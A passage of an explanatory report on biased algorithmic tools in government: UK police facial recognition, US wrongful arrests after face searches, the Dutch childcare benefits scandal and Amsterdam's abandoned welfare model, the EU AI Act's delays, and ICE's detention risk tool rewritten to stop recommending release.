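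They also kept the problem from at least one regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. According to Wilding and Boffey, Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

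### Whether officers catch the mistakes

The police and the Home Office cite human review in their defence. They treat a match as intelligence, never as evidence, and two people must look at it before anyone acts on it. The Home Office also points out that these safeguards existed before the laboratory's test and that the police have since reissued the training and guidance. In November 2025, the NPCC's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests after searches of the national database.

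The defence is partly reasonable, because the laboratory tested only the software and a careful operator will reject many wrong candidates. But the software picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect, so the operator has to distinguish between unusually similar faces. A lack of reports is also weak evidence, because a person who is wrongly arrested may never learn that the software suggested them.

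Alvi Choudhury found out about the face search only because he complained. In January 2026, police arrested the 26-year-old software engineer at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. Wilding reports that he spent ten hours in a cell before officers from Thames Valley Police interviewed him and showed him a picture of the suspect, another South Asian man. When he asked whether the picture looked like him, the officers laughed. His photograph was in the database because police had mistakenly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

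Thames Valley Police later wrote that Choudhury's arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves. This weakens the case for human review, since the officers who were supposed to correct the software's mistake had agreed with it. The arrest fits the higher false positive rate for Asian people, but one example can't prove that the bias caused it.

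In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man they had arrested over stalking offences. He was 32nd on the software's list of possible matches. So low a ranking is very little reason to suspect someone, so an officer must have been responsible for most of the mistake. The software's bias may have helped put him on the list, but the force could have avoided the arrest by checking more carefully.

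### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it on the same volunteers and much the same database. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale, the software found the right person in all 3,513 searches and never returned a wrong one, so error rates did not differ between groups.

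Outside that range, errors and some of the differences between groups returned. At a threshold of 2010, 5% of searches for people not in the database gave a false match. The rate was higher for people under 42, but differences by race were not statistically significant. At a much stricter threshold of 7727, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people.

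The new algorithm is clearly better than Cognitec's on these photographs, but its perfect score means the test was too easy to show where it starts to fail. Blurred stills from security cameras would be more informative, and a database of 19 million faces would give it more chances to make a mistake. If real photographs score lower, forces may again ask for a lower threshold, and changing the algorithm alone would not prevent this.

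The replacement is also late. In December 2025, the Home Office expected to test it in operation early the next year, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it would go into use in 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office said that forces would be able to introduce it from 2027. By then, the biased system will have remained in use for more than two years after police chiefs learned of the problem.

### Live cameras in Essex

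Some forces also use live face recognition, in which a camera, often on a police van, scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist of wanted people. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the British parliament's research office for science and technology. That month, the ICO, the data protection regulator, disclosed in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police had paused its use of the technology because of possible problems with accuracy and bias.

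Essex Police had commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test its cameras. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe how 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford. The system recognised about half of those on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black people than people of other ethnicities, and was better at recognising men than women.

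This is a different kind of bias from the one in the national database. A Black person on the watchlist was more likely to be correctly identified, so a wanted white person had a better chance of walking past unnoticed. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, thought this unfairness needed further investigation. The National Physical Laboratory tested the same technology separately and found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

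Wrong identifications were rare. Of the six, four were of Black people, who made up a quarter of the sample. If race made no difference and the errors were independent, four or more of the six would involve Black people about 4% of the time. That is a reason to collect more data, but six errors are too few to show how large the bias is.

Essex Police worked with its supplier to update the software, sought another academic assessment and changed its procedures. It then announced that it was confident enough to resume. Pausing first was a better response than the NPCC's, although Essex gave up much less, because it could still look for wanted people by its ordinary methods and could restart within months.

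### The inspectorate's findings and the promised law

When the Home Office published the laboratory's results, it asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police search stored photographs. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Citing those findings, CaraComp reports that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. Only 14% did under the strict setting used in 2024, so that setting could hardly have produced the higher rate.

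The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found weaknesses in the human safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes them as saying that some investigators did not know the results were "intelligence rather than evidence". In a few cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. Some users uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, and some forces kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Police did not always record their searches, so nobody knows how often a false match led to an arrest.

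These findings undermine the argument that human review makes the software's bias harmless, though they do not mean that most officers are careless. The NPCC's lead on face recognition, Ben Russell, said that police remained committed to responsible use. Earlier audits by the data protection regulator, the ICO, also weaken that argument. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the five forces the ICO examined complied with data protection rules less well when searching stored photographs than when using face recognition live.

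Britain has no law specifically on police face recognition. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached privacy, data protection and equality law by using live face recognition. Forces then paused live use for nearly two years but continued to search stored photographs. According to Wilding, all five permanent biometrics commissioners since 2013 have called for stronger regulation.

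On 4 November 2026, the government promised a new legal framework. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out plans for an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if it broke the rules. Police technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and forces would have to follow a legal code of practice. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

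Compulsory tests would not have been enough in 2024, because the government had already commissioned a test that found the bias. The outcome depended on the threshold that police chose afterwards. The new code could address this by requiring forces to publish their threshold, test the software at that setting, and tell the watchdog before changing it. The government has not yet announced such a rule. It has announced that officers must believe wanted people could be present in an area, which makes sense for live cameras but has little bearing on a database search.

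### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American police departments choose their own software and rules, and their databases may include driving licence photographs or pictures collected from the internet. By August 2023, six people had publicly reported that police falsely accused them after a face search, and all six were Black. Three of the cases were in Detroit.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his family, for stealing watches from a shop. Face search software had matched a poor-quality still from a security camera to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had not seen the theft in person then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police held Williams for about 30 hours. In 2023, the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had picked her photograph from a set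 that police had put together after a face search.

These cases suggest group bias because they fit the higher false positive rates that NIST measured for Black people. The pattern is much stronger evidence than any single arrest, but it could have other causes. More than three quarters of Detroit's residents are Black, so most people its police wrongly arrest would probably be Black even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Police may also search more often for Black suspects. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how many searches each department ran, for whom and at what threshold, which the six cases don't show.

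Two later cases show careless use without any sign of racial bias. In Fargo, North Dakota, police investigating a bank fraud used a face match to identify Angela Lipps, a white grandmother from Tennessee, as a suspect. A detective compared her pictures with the suspect and judged the match correct. Officers arrested her in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee during the crimes. Police could have requested those records before the arrest. Some tests have found higher false positive rates for women, but in the British test the difference between white women and white men was too small to be significant.

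In the Jacksonville case, police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Face search software gave a 93% match to Robert Dillon, a white man who lived about 300 miles away. Police arrested Dillon in 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The score measures how similar two faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same person, and several strangers in a large database may score that high.

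Witnesses also picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup, but this did not independently confirm the match, because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the man they had seen. An honest witness is likely to choose the lookalike, especially if the real culprit is not in the lineup. The same problem affected Woodruff, so this method can lead to the arrest of a wrongly matched person of any race.

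Some campaigners would ban police face recognition altogether. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers it too dangerous even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Detroit chose a narrower remedy when it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed only by a photo lineup. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime, such as a phone record that places the person at the scene.

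## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud and made them repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which applications its staff checked. For at least two and a half years, the model gave people a higher risk score if they were not Dutch citizens. The model is the best-known part of the scandal, but most of the damage came after it had selected applications, from strict rules and the officials who applied them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amsterdam later tried to build a welfare model without these faults, but gave up after a live test.

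### How the model chose applications

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can get part of their childcare costs back from the state, and about 583,000 households do. The benefits office, a division of the tax authority, pays in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, so it has to rely on what parents tell it. Criminals exploited this by bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and claiming benefits in their names. Politicians had been pressing for tougher checks since 2011, and the Bulgarian fraud increased the pressure.

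*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, contains the fullest description of the model. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery, each worth a number of points. The model used it to give every application that month a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff then checked the 100 highest by hand, although the office also described the rule as checking everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. The staff could not see why the model had picked an application.

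The label was "incorrect application", a much broader category than fraud that includes honest mistakes. The office's director told the regulator that the office aimed to catch errors early, so that parents would not face large repayments at the end of the year. But according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff who reviewed these applications could mark a parent as a fraudster no matter how small the error was.

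### How nationality entered the score

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the scorecard from May 2018, the two answers were nine points apart. The director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not by itself produce a high one. The regulator found records of the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013.

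The regulator found that the model did not penalise people for having dual nationality, although some press reports, including one reposted in the AI Incident Database, say that it did. The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch, and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The confusion is understandable, because the office also kept Dutch people's second nationalities on file until June 2020, without any legal basis. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality, including the one in the model.

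The office had a legitimate reason to know people's nationality, since foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country legally. But none of the model's indicators measured legal residence. The regulator concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information and that the model discriminated by nationality without objective justification. The regulator did not call this racial discrimination or ethnic profiling.

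Amnesty International calls the use of citizenship as an indicator racial profiling, and argues that it shows the designers believed foreigners were more likely to cheat. The government replied that taking citizenship into account does not make nationality a risk factor. That is a weak defence, because citizenship changed the score. Amnesty's conclusion about the designers' beliefs is less certain, since a model trained on past cases can give weight to an indicator without anyone intending it, although somebody did decide to include citizenship as a possible indicator.

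The office removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications. If it had still improved the predictions, the office might have kept it.

### What followed a flag

A high score could delay a payment while staff asked the parent for documents. If the documents were in order, the office paid the benefit along with any arrears. But Amnesty International reports that a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own share of the costs, was enough for the office to reclaim all past benefits and stop future ones.

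Having to repay the whole benefit hit poor families hardest, because the state reimbursed a larger share of their childcare costs. Amnesty gives rates of 96% for a family on a low income and a third for one on a high income. If two such families each spent €12,000 a year on childcare and both forgot the same signature, the poorer one would have to repay €11,520 and the richer one about €4,000.

If staff had marked a parent as a fraudster and the debt was over €3,000, the office automatically added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking whether the parent had acted on purpose. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments. The office used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly, and the debts of both families in the example would have exceeded it.

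Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, which made it almost impossible to contest the decision. The office also had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them. Going to court rarely helped. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could take a parent's circumstances into account.

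### How much of the harm came from the model

The model cannot have caused the harm to every victim, because the compensation scheme covers benefits paid as early as 2005, eight years before the model existed. The number of checks also suggests that the model played a limited role. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected 8,400 between 2013 and 2019, while the government has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims. The comparison is rough because staff may have checked more than 100 applications in some months.

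Officials had other ways of choosing whom to investigate. A special team looked for organised fraud, mostly by investigating childcare providers, and parents could come under suspicion because of the provider they used. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the office had been disproportionately harsh on 232 families in one such investigation.

Staff also searched by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the office investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Selecting applicants by nationality is better evidence of prejudice than the scorecard, because staff chose the group themselves. The tax authority also kept an unlawful register of at least 244,273 suspected fraudsters and consulted it when drawing up risk models.

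Amnesty International blames the model for only part of the harm. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families the office checked, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined many of those who had made a mistake. Under a milder rule, a biased model would still have discriminated, but its victims would mostly have faced delays and extra paperwork. The severe harm required a way of selecting people, officials who treated mistakes as fraud, and a rule that made any mistake extremely expensive.

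### What officials knew

In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the office had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensating the victims.

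The tax authority told the data protection regulator in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the benefits office admitted that the authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete. The officials who wrote the first reply may have hidden the model's use of nationality, or they may not have known about it. The evidence that officials knowingly continued to apply a harmful rule is therefore stronger than the evidence that they knowingly used a biased model.

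Parliament investigated the scandal twice. In December 2020, a committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. In February 2024, a broader inquiry into the government's fraud policy found that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law, and warned that such a scandal could happen again.

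### Victims, debts and compensation

Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply for compensation. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) describes the state of the compensation process at the end of 2025.

| Compensation at 31 December 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Minimum payment | €30,000 |
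| Average payment | €40,418 |
| Parents awarded more than €90,000 | 1,864 |

The payment includes €500 for every half-year that a parent's problems lasted, so ten years of problems add €10,000. Public bodies have also cancelled about €1 billion of victims' debts.

The number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) says that NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos. If these sources are right, the true number is closer to 24,000.

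Palmen replied to parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The argument is mostly about parents whose benefits the office stopped because they had supposedly not answered its letters. Assessors had treated some of them as victims because the office could not show that it had written to them. Palmen says that even where records of the letters exist, they show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. She refuses to reassess anyone because doing so would be difficult and would frighten parents. The policy is humane, but it means nobody will find out how many payments were mistaken.

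Parents can claim more if their losses were greater. By June 2026, over 20,000 had done so, and the ministry expected about 26,000 to do so eventually. The government wants to settle these claims by the end of 2027, which looks unlikely. Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH), the foundation that most of these parents choose, completes about 300 cases a month but would need to complete at least 675 to meet that deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). SGH's own *Leermonitor* (2026) counted 6,181 people in the process at the end of July. At 300 a month, those cases alone would take until the spring of 2028.

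Palmen told parliament in October that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, as Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports. The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. By the end of 2025, parents had received only about €1.7 billion in compensation through the basic scheme.

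### Children taken into care

Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities took 1,115 children of recognised victims into care between 2015 and 2020. Later counts, which covered more parents and a longer period, passed 2,000. Many people conclude that the tax authority caused these removals, which is plausible because debt and eviction put families under strain.

The best statistical evidence on whether the scandal caused families to lose their children is a 2022 study by Statistics Netherlands. It compared victims with similar families that the scandal had not affected, and found no sign that becoming a victim made a child protection measure more likely. These measures were more common among victims than in the population as a whole, but victims also tended to have other characteristics that go with them, such as a low income. The study's average can hide individual families in which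 the debts made the difference, and its result depends on how similar the comparison families really were. The counts of victims who lost their children therefore don't show how many lost them because of the scandal.

Reviewing individual case files could provide better answers. The government had promised to have the files of all the removals reassessed, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that this will not happen for now.

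The evidence of other harm to children is firmer. In September 2026 an independent examination attributed the psychiatric problems of two parents from Nijverdal and their children to the scandal. Their lawyer says this is the first time anyone has established such a link in a civil case (Hart van Nederland, *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders*, 2026). A court in The Hague has since held the state liable for the damage that one victim's children suffered. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government how it will respond.

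### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Officials in Amsterdam knew about the scandal and wanted to show that a city could score welfare applicants fairly. Their model, Smart Check, was meant to send fewer applicants to investigators while finding more of the applications with problems. The city gave reporters several versions of the model and data on real applications. *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes what happened.

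The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score, so caseworkers, unlike the staff at the benefits office, could see why it had flagged someone. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They also defined fairness in advance to mean that no group should bear more than its share of wrongful investigations. They had to choose one definition because common measures of fairness conflict, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

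The first version failed the city's test. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, even though it had no information about nationality. The city also tested its human caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. They had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

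The engineers then reweighted the training data, so that some examples counted for more than others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 50 of 100 incorrect applications come from people with a non-Western background. If each of these counts as 0.6 of an application and each of the others as 1.4, the model learns as if 30 came from non-Western applicants and 70 from everyone else. It is then less likely to associate errors with the details that non-Western applicants tend to share. After the real reweighting, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also seemed to be about 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

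In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. Smart Check also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating, so the pilot met neither of the city's goals.

It is unclear why the results changed. The reweighting had balanced the errors in old investigations, and new applicants may have differed from the people investigated then. Chance may also have contributed, because a pilot of this size produces few wrongful flags in any one group.

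The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, had opposed the project from the start. Its members doubted that fraud was a big enough problem to justify the system, and worried about how it would affect people already in a difficult position. Equal error rates would not have resolved either concern. Benefit recipients elsewhere have similar doubts. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which even the prospect of a right to appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in AI, and did not change their basic opposition to its use in welfare decisions.

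The city could not be sure that Smart Check was not discriminating, and abandoned it in November 2023. It had spent about €500,000.

Careful engineering did not remove the bias in Amsterdam. The pilot shows that passing a test on old data is not enough, though one small pilot of one model in one city does not prove that a fair model is impossible. The city's care was still worthwhile, because it measured the results on real applicants and stopped within months, while the tax authority used nationality for years. Stopping did not make the process fair, because the work went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own measurements, also wrongly flagged some groups more than others.

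### The European rules and their delay

Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia also score people who receive benefits, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* The article reports that the Danish and French algorithms assigned a higher risk based on nationality or low income. Amnesty International warned in November 2024 that Denmark's fraud detection puts benefit recipients at risk of discrimination and excessive surveillance, according to Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). The Dutch tax authority still uses software to select people for checks. In August 2025, the data protection regulator asked it for a plan to test these tools, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

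The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess who is entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare a decision, but never those that profile people, so a model like the Dutch one would probably count as high-risk even if it only picked applications for a person to check.

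Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it so that people can understand and overrule it. Public bodies that use one must first assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. They must also put trained staff in charge of it and inform the people subject to it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

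Complying with these duties would have exposed several faults in the Dutch model. Anyone carrying out an impact assessment should have questioned the citizenship indicator, and staff would have had a right to some explanation of the scores. The Act would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule or the €3,000 threshold, because officials could apply both without AI.

The duties were due to start in August 2026 for welfare systems, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they were already using comply, so people may wait longest for protection from those systems.

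## A US immigration detention tool rewritten to stop recommending release

When Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone for deportation, its officers often have to decide whether to hold that person until an immigration court rules. Since 2013, officers nationwide have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to help them decide. Its designers promised that it would reserve detention for people who were dangerous or likely to flee. In June 2017, ICE rewrote the program so that it could no longer recommend release, even for people it rated low risk on both counts. Officials created this bias by editing a rule, rather than through training data or a badly chosen label.

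### How the tool scored people

ICE kept the scoring rules for its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) secret. Evans and Koulish published them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) after fighting for government records for more than six years. The RCA was a points system that officials wrote by hand, not a model trained on past cases. Evans and Koulish also asked for the evidence behind the points and received none.

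The public safety score came mainly from criminal records, including some charges that never led to a conviction. Under the original rules, up to 4 points meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium and 12 or more high. The flight risk score came mostly from an interview. For example, having no stable address added two points, while having a US-citizen spouse or child subtracted two. A total of −5 or below meant low risk, and 2 or above meant high.

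The program used the two risk levels to recommend that ICE release the person under supervision, detain them unless they paid a bond, or detain them without bond. It could also leave the decision to a supervisor. At first it recommended release only for people who were low risk on both scores. If the law required ICE to detain someone, the program recommended detention without bond whatever the scores. A supervisor made every final decision and could override the recommendation by giving a reason.

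Some of the points had little to do with danger. A drink-driving charge added seven points, as many as intentional homicide. But the program treated drink-driving as a minor offence when it recommended how securely ICE should hold the same person. Evans and Koulish conclude that the points followed the government's enforcement priorities. The discrepancy supports their conclusion, since a real estimate of danger would be the same whether the program was advising on release or on security level.

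### What supervisors did with the advice

ICE's own figures from early 2013 show that its risk classification program almost never recommended release. Before he and Evans published those figures, Koulish (2018) argued in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* that ICE now had the means to detain only dangerous people and supervise the rest.

| Early 2013, whole country | Program recommended | Supervisors decided |
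|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain, but allow bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Leave it to a supervisor | 20% | – |

Supervisors overrode a quarter of the program's recommendations, most often because it had recommended bond for people in expedited removal, a fast-track deportation without a court hearing. ICE soon corrected this fault by making the program recommend detention for them automatically. Other overrides followed local habit. Supervisors refused the recommended bond in about 30% of cases involving drink-driving, and some offices never offered bond to such people.

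ICE changed the program to match those offices' decisions rather than telling the offices to follow it. In January 2014, it raised the points for drug possession and lowered the cut-offs for public safety, so that one recent conviction for possession now made someone a medium risk. According to a memo, the revision would bring recommendations closer to supervisors' decisions and reduce overrides. Evans and Koulish write that ICE had no evidence that people rated low risk had gone on to commit crimes. Officials built the offices' habits into this program by hand, whereas Amazon's résumé ranker had learned its employer's habits from data.

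In February 2015 the Obama administration went further, adding 14 flight risk points for anyone who had entered without authorisation since the start of 2014. That was usually enough to have them rated high risk. These people were a priority for deportation, but recent arrivals are not necessarily more likely to flee. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

### The same woman under four sets of rules

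A hypothetical woman entered the country without authorisation in 2010 and has no criminal record. She has lived at the same address for years with her daughter, a US citizen. Living with family, having a settled address and having a citizen child each take points off her flight risk score, and nothing else affects it. Her public safety score is always 0.

| Rules introduced | Flight risk points | Flight risk level | Recommendation |
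|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | −1 −1 −2 = −4 | Medium | Leave it to a supervisor |
| January 2014 | −3 −3 −3 = −9 | Low | Release |
| February 2015 | −1 −1 −1 = −3 | Low | Release |
| June 2017 | Changed again | Low (assumed) | Leave it to a supervisor, or detain |

ICE changed the tool's recommendation for the woman by rewriting its rules. Her circumstances stayed the same, and nobody collected new data or trained a new model. The 2014 rules helped her because they gave more weight to family ties. If she had crossed the border in February 2014 instead of 2010, the 2015 rules would have raised her score from −3 to 11, which would have classified her as a high flight risk and left the decision to a supervisor. In 2017, ICE removed the only recommendation that would have let her go home without a supervisor having to choose release. British police chiefs likewise changed the results of their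 face searches by adjusting a threshold, without changing the algorithm.

### What happened after June 2017

Reuters revealed the change in June 2018. According to Evans and Koulish, it also reported that detention of people with no criminal history had tripled. The program can explain only part of that increase, because ICE was also arresting more such people.

The most detailed figures come from a lawsuit against ICE's New York office. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), prepared for the plaintiffs, analysed more than 20,000 of the office's decisions using ICE's own records. Before the change, ICE released 40% of the people whom the program rated low risk on both scores, and offered bond to another 7%. Afterwards it released 3% and offered bond to 1%. The declaration's yearly tables also let readers separate the first months of 2017 from earlier years.

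| Low-risk people in New York | Number | Program recommended release | ICE released or offered bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to December 2016 | 719 | 451 (63%) | 377 (52%) |
| January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 (95%) | 32 (21%) |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0 | 12 (4%) |

In early 2017, the program was still recommending release for nearly all low-risk people, but ICE was already detaining most of them. The New York office had therefore become much stricter before the program stopped recommending release. Across all risk levels, the share of people the office released or offered bond had already fallen from 40% in 2014 to 8% in 2015, the year the program stopped recommending bond. The number of cases also halved that year, so ICE may have been arresting different people.

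In 2018, the program left 144 of 163 cases involving low-risk people in New York to a supervisor instead of recommending detention, but ICE still detained 158 of the 163 without bond. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* was therefore not quite right to say that the program now always recommended detention. The ABA Journal reported an ICE spokesman's statement that the program could still recommend bond, but in New York it had not done so since February 2015.

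*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) provides better evidence that the edit itself caused some detentions. It compares decisions just before and just after 5 June 2017, when little else should have changed. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell suddenly from about 10% to about 5%. ICE had also changed the program to refer far fewer cases to supervisors, and the program now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

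Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the program's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterward, they overrode the advice to detain only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to block those overrides. This looks more like obedience than ordinary automation bias, because ICE officers, unlike the judges who see risk scores in criminal cases, answer to the agency that wrote the recommendation.

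### *Velesaca v. Decker*

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, brought the New York lawsuit in February 2020. They accused the office of secretly refusing to release almost anyone. ICE replied that it had no such policy and considered each person individually. It pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or a pending criminal charge. It also said that more people nationwide were missing their court hearings after release.

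In *Velesaca v. Decker*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein (2020) was not convinced that criminal records explained the sudden rise in detention. He reasoned that they could do so only if the people ICE arrested had suddenly changed, but the evidence showed more arrests of people without a criminal background. In a preliminary finding before trial, he concluded that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, and he ordered the office not to apply stricter standards than it had before 6 June 2017. He refused to order ICE to give more weight to disabilities, because the plaintiffs had no data showing that it ignored them.

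In December 2020, NYCLU (2020) told the court that ICE was still using the edited program and that the agency's own witness had admitted it had changed no substantive policy to comply with the order. The two sides settled in March 2022. NYCLU's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) requires ICE's New York office to make an individual decision about each person it arrests and has discretion to release. Officers must record their reasons on a worksheet, and ICE must share data every quarter, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). The agency also promised not to adopt a blanket no-release policy, but it did not have to reach any particular result.

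### A policy choice or a decision already made?

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said it removed the release recommendation to comply with an executive order that Donald Trump signed in early 2017. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing some immigrants while they wait for a deportation hearing. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) quotes the department's statement.

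There is a reasonable case that the change was lawful. Under the statute, the government "may" detain people during deportation proceedings or release them, and courts can't review ICE's discretionary decisions in individual cases. The regulations require the person to show that they are not dangerous and will come to court. The program only gave advice, and the Obama administration had already rewritten it to suit its priorities. A new administration could legitimately want officers to be stricter.

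But this defends a stricter policy, not a refusal to release anyone. ICE accepted in court that the law required individual decisions, and it never argued that a blanket policy would be legal. It said that people could ask an immigration judge for bond, but they could wait weeks or months for a hearing. The plaintiffs said that judges granted bond to about 40% of people who got a hearing. An individual assessment can still end in detention. Jose Velesaca, after whom the case is named, was denied bond at his first hearing because the judge was worried by his drink-driving record.

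Critics say the program presented a decision ICE had already made as an individual assessment. Officers ask dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more, according to *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a case about access to ICE's records. After June 2017, no answer could lead the program to recommend release. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* argues that the 2015 and 2017 edits together left the program with only one real recommendation, detention without bond.

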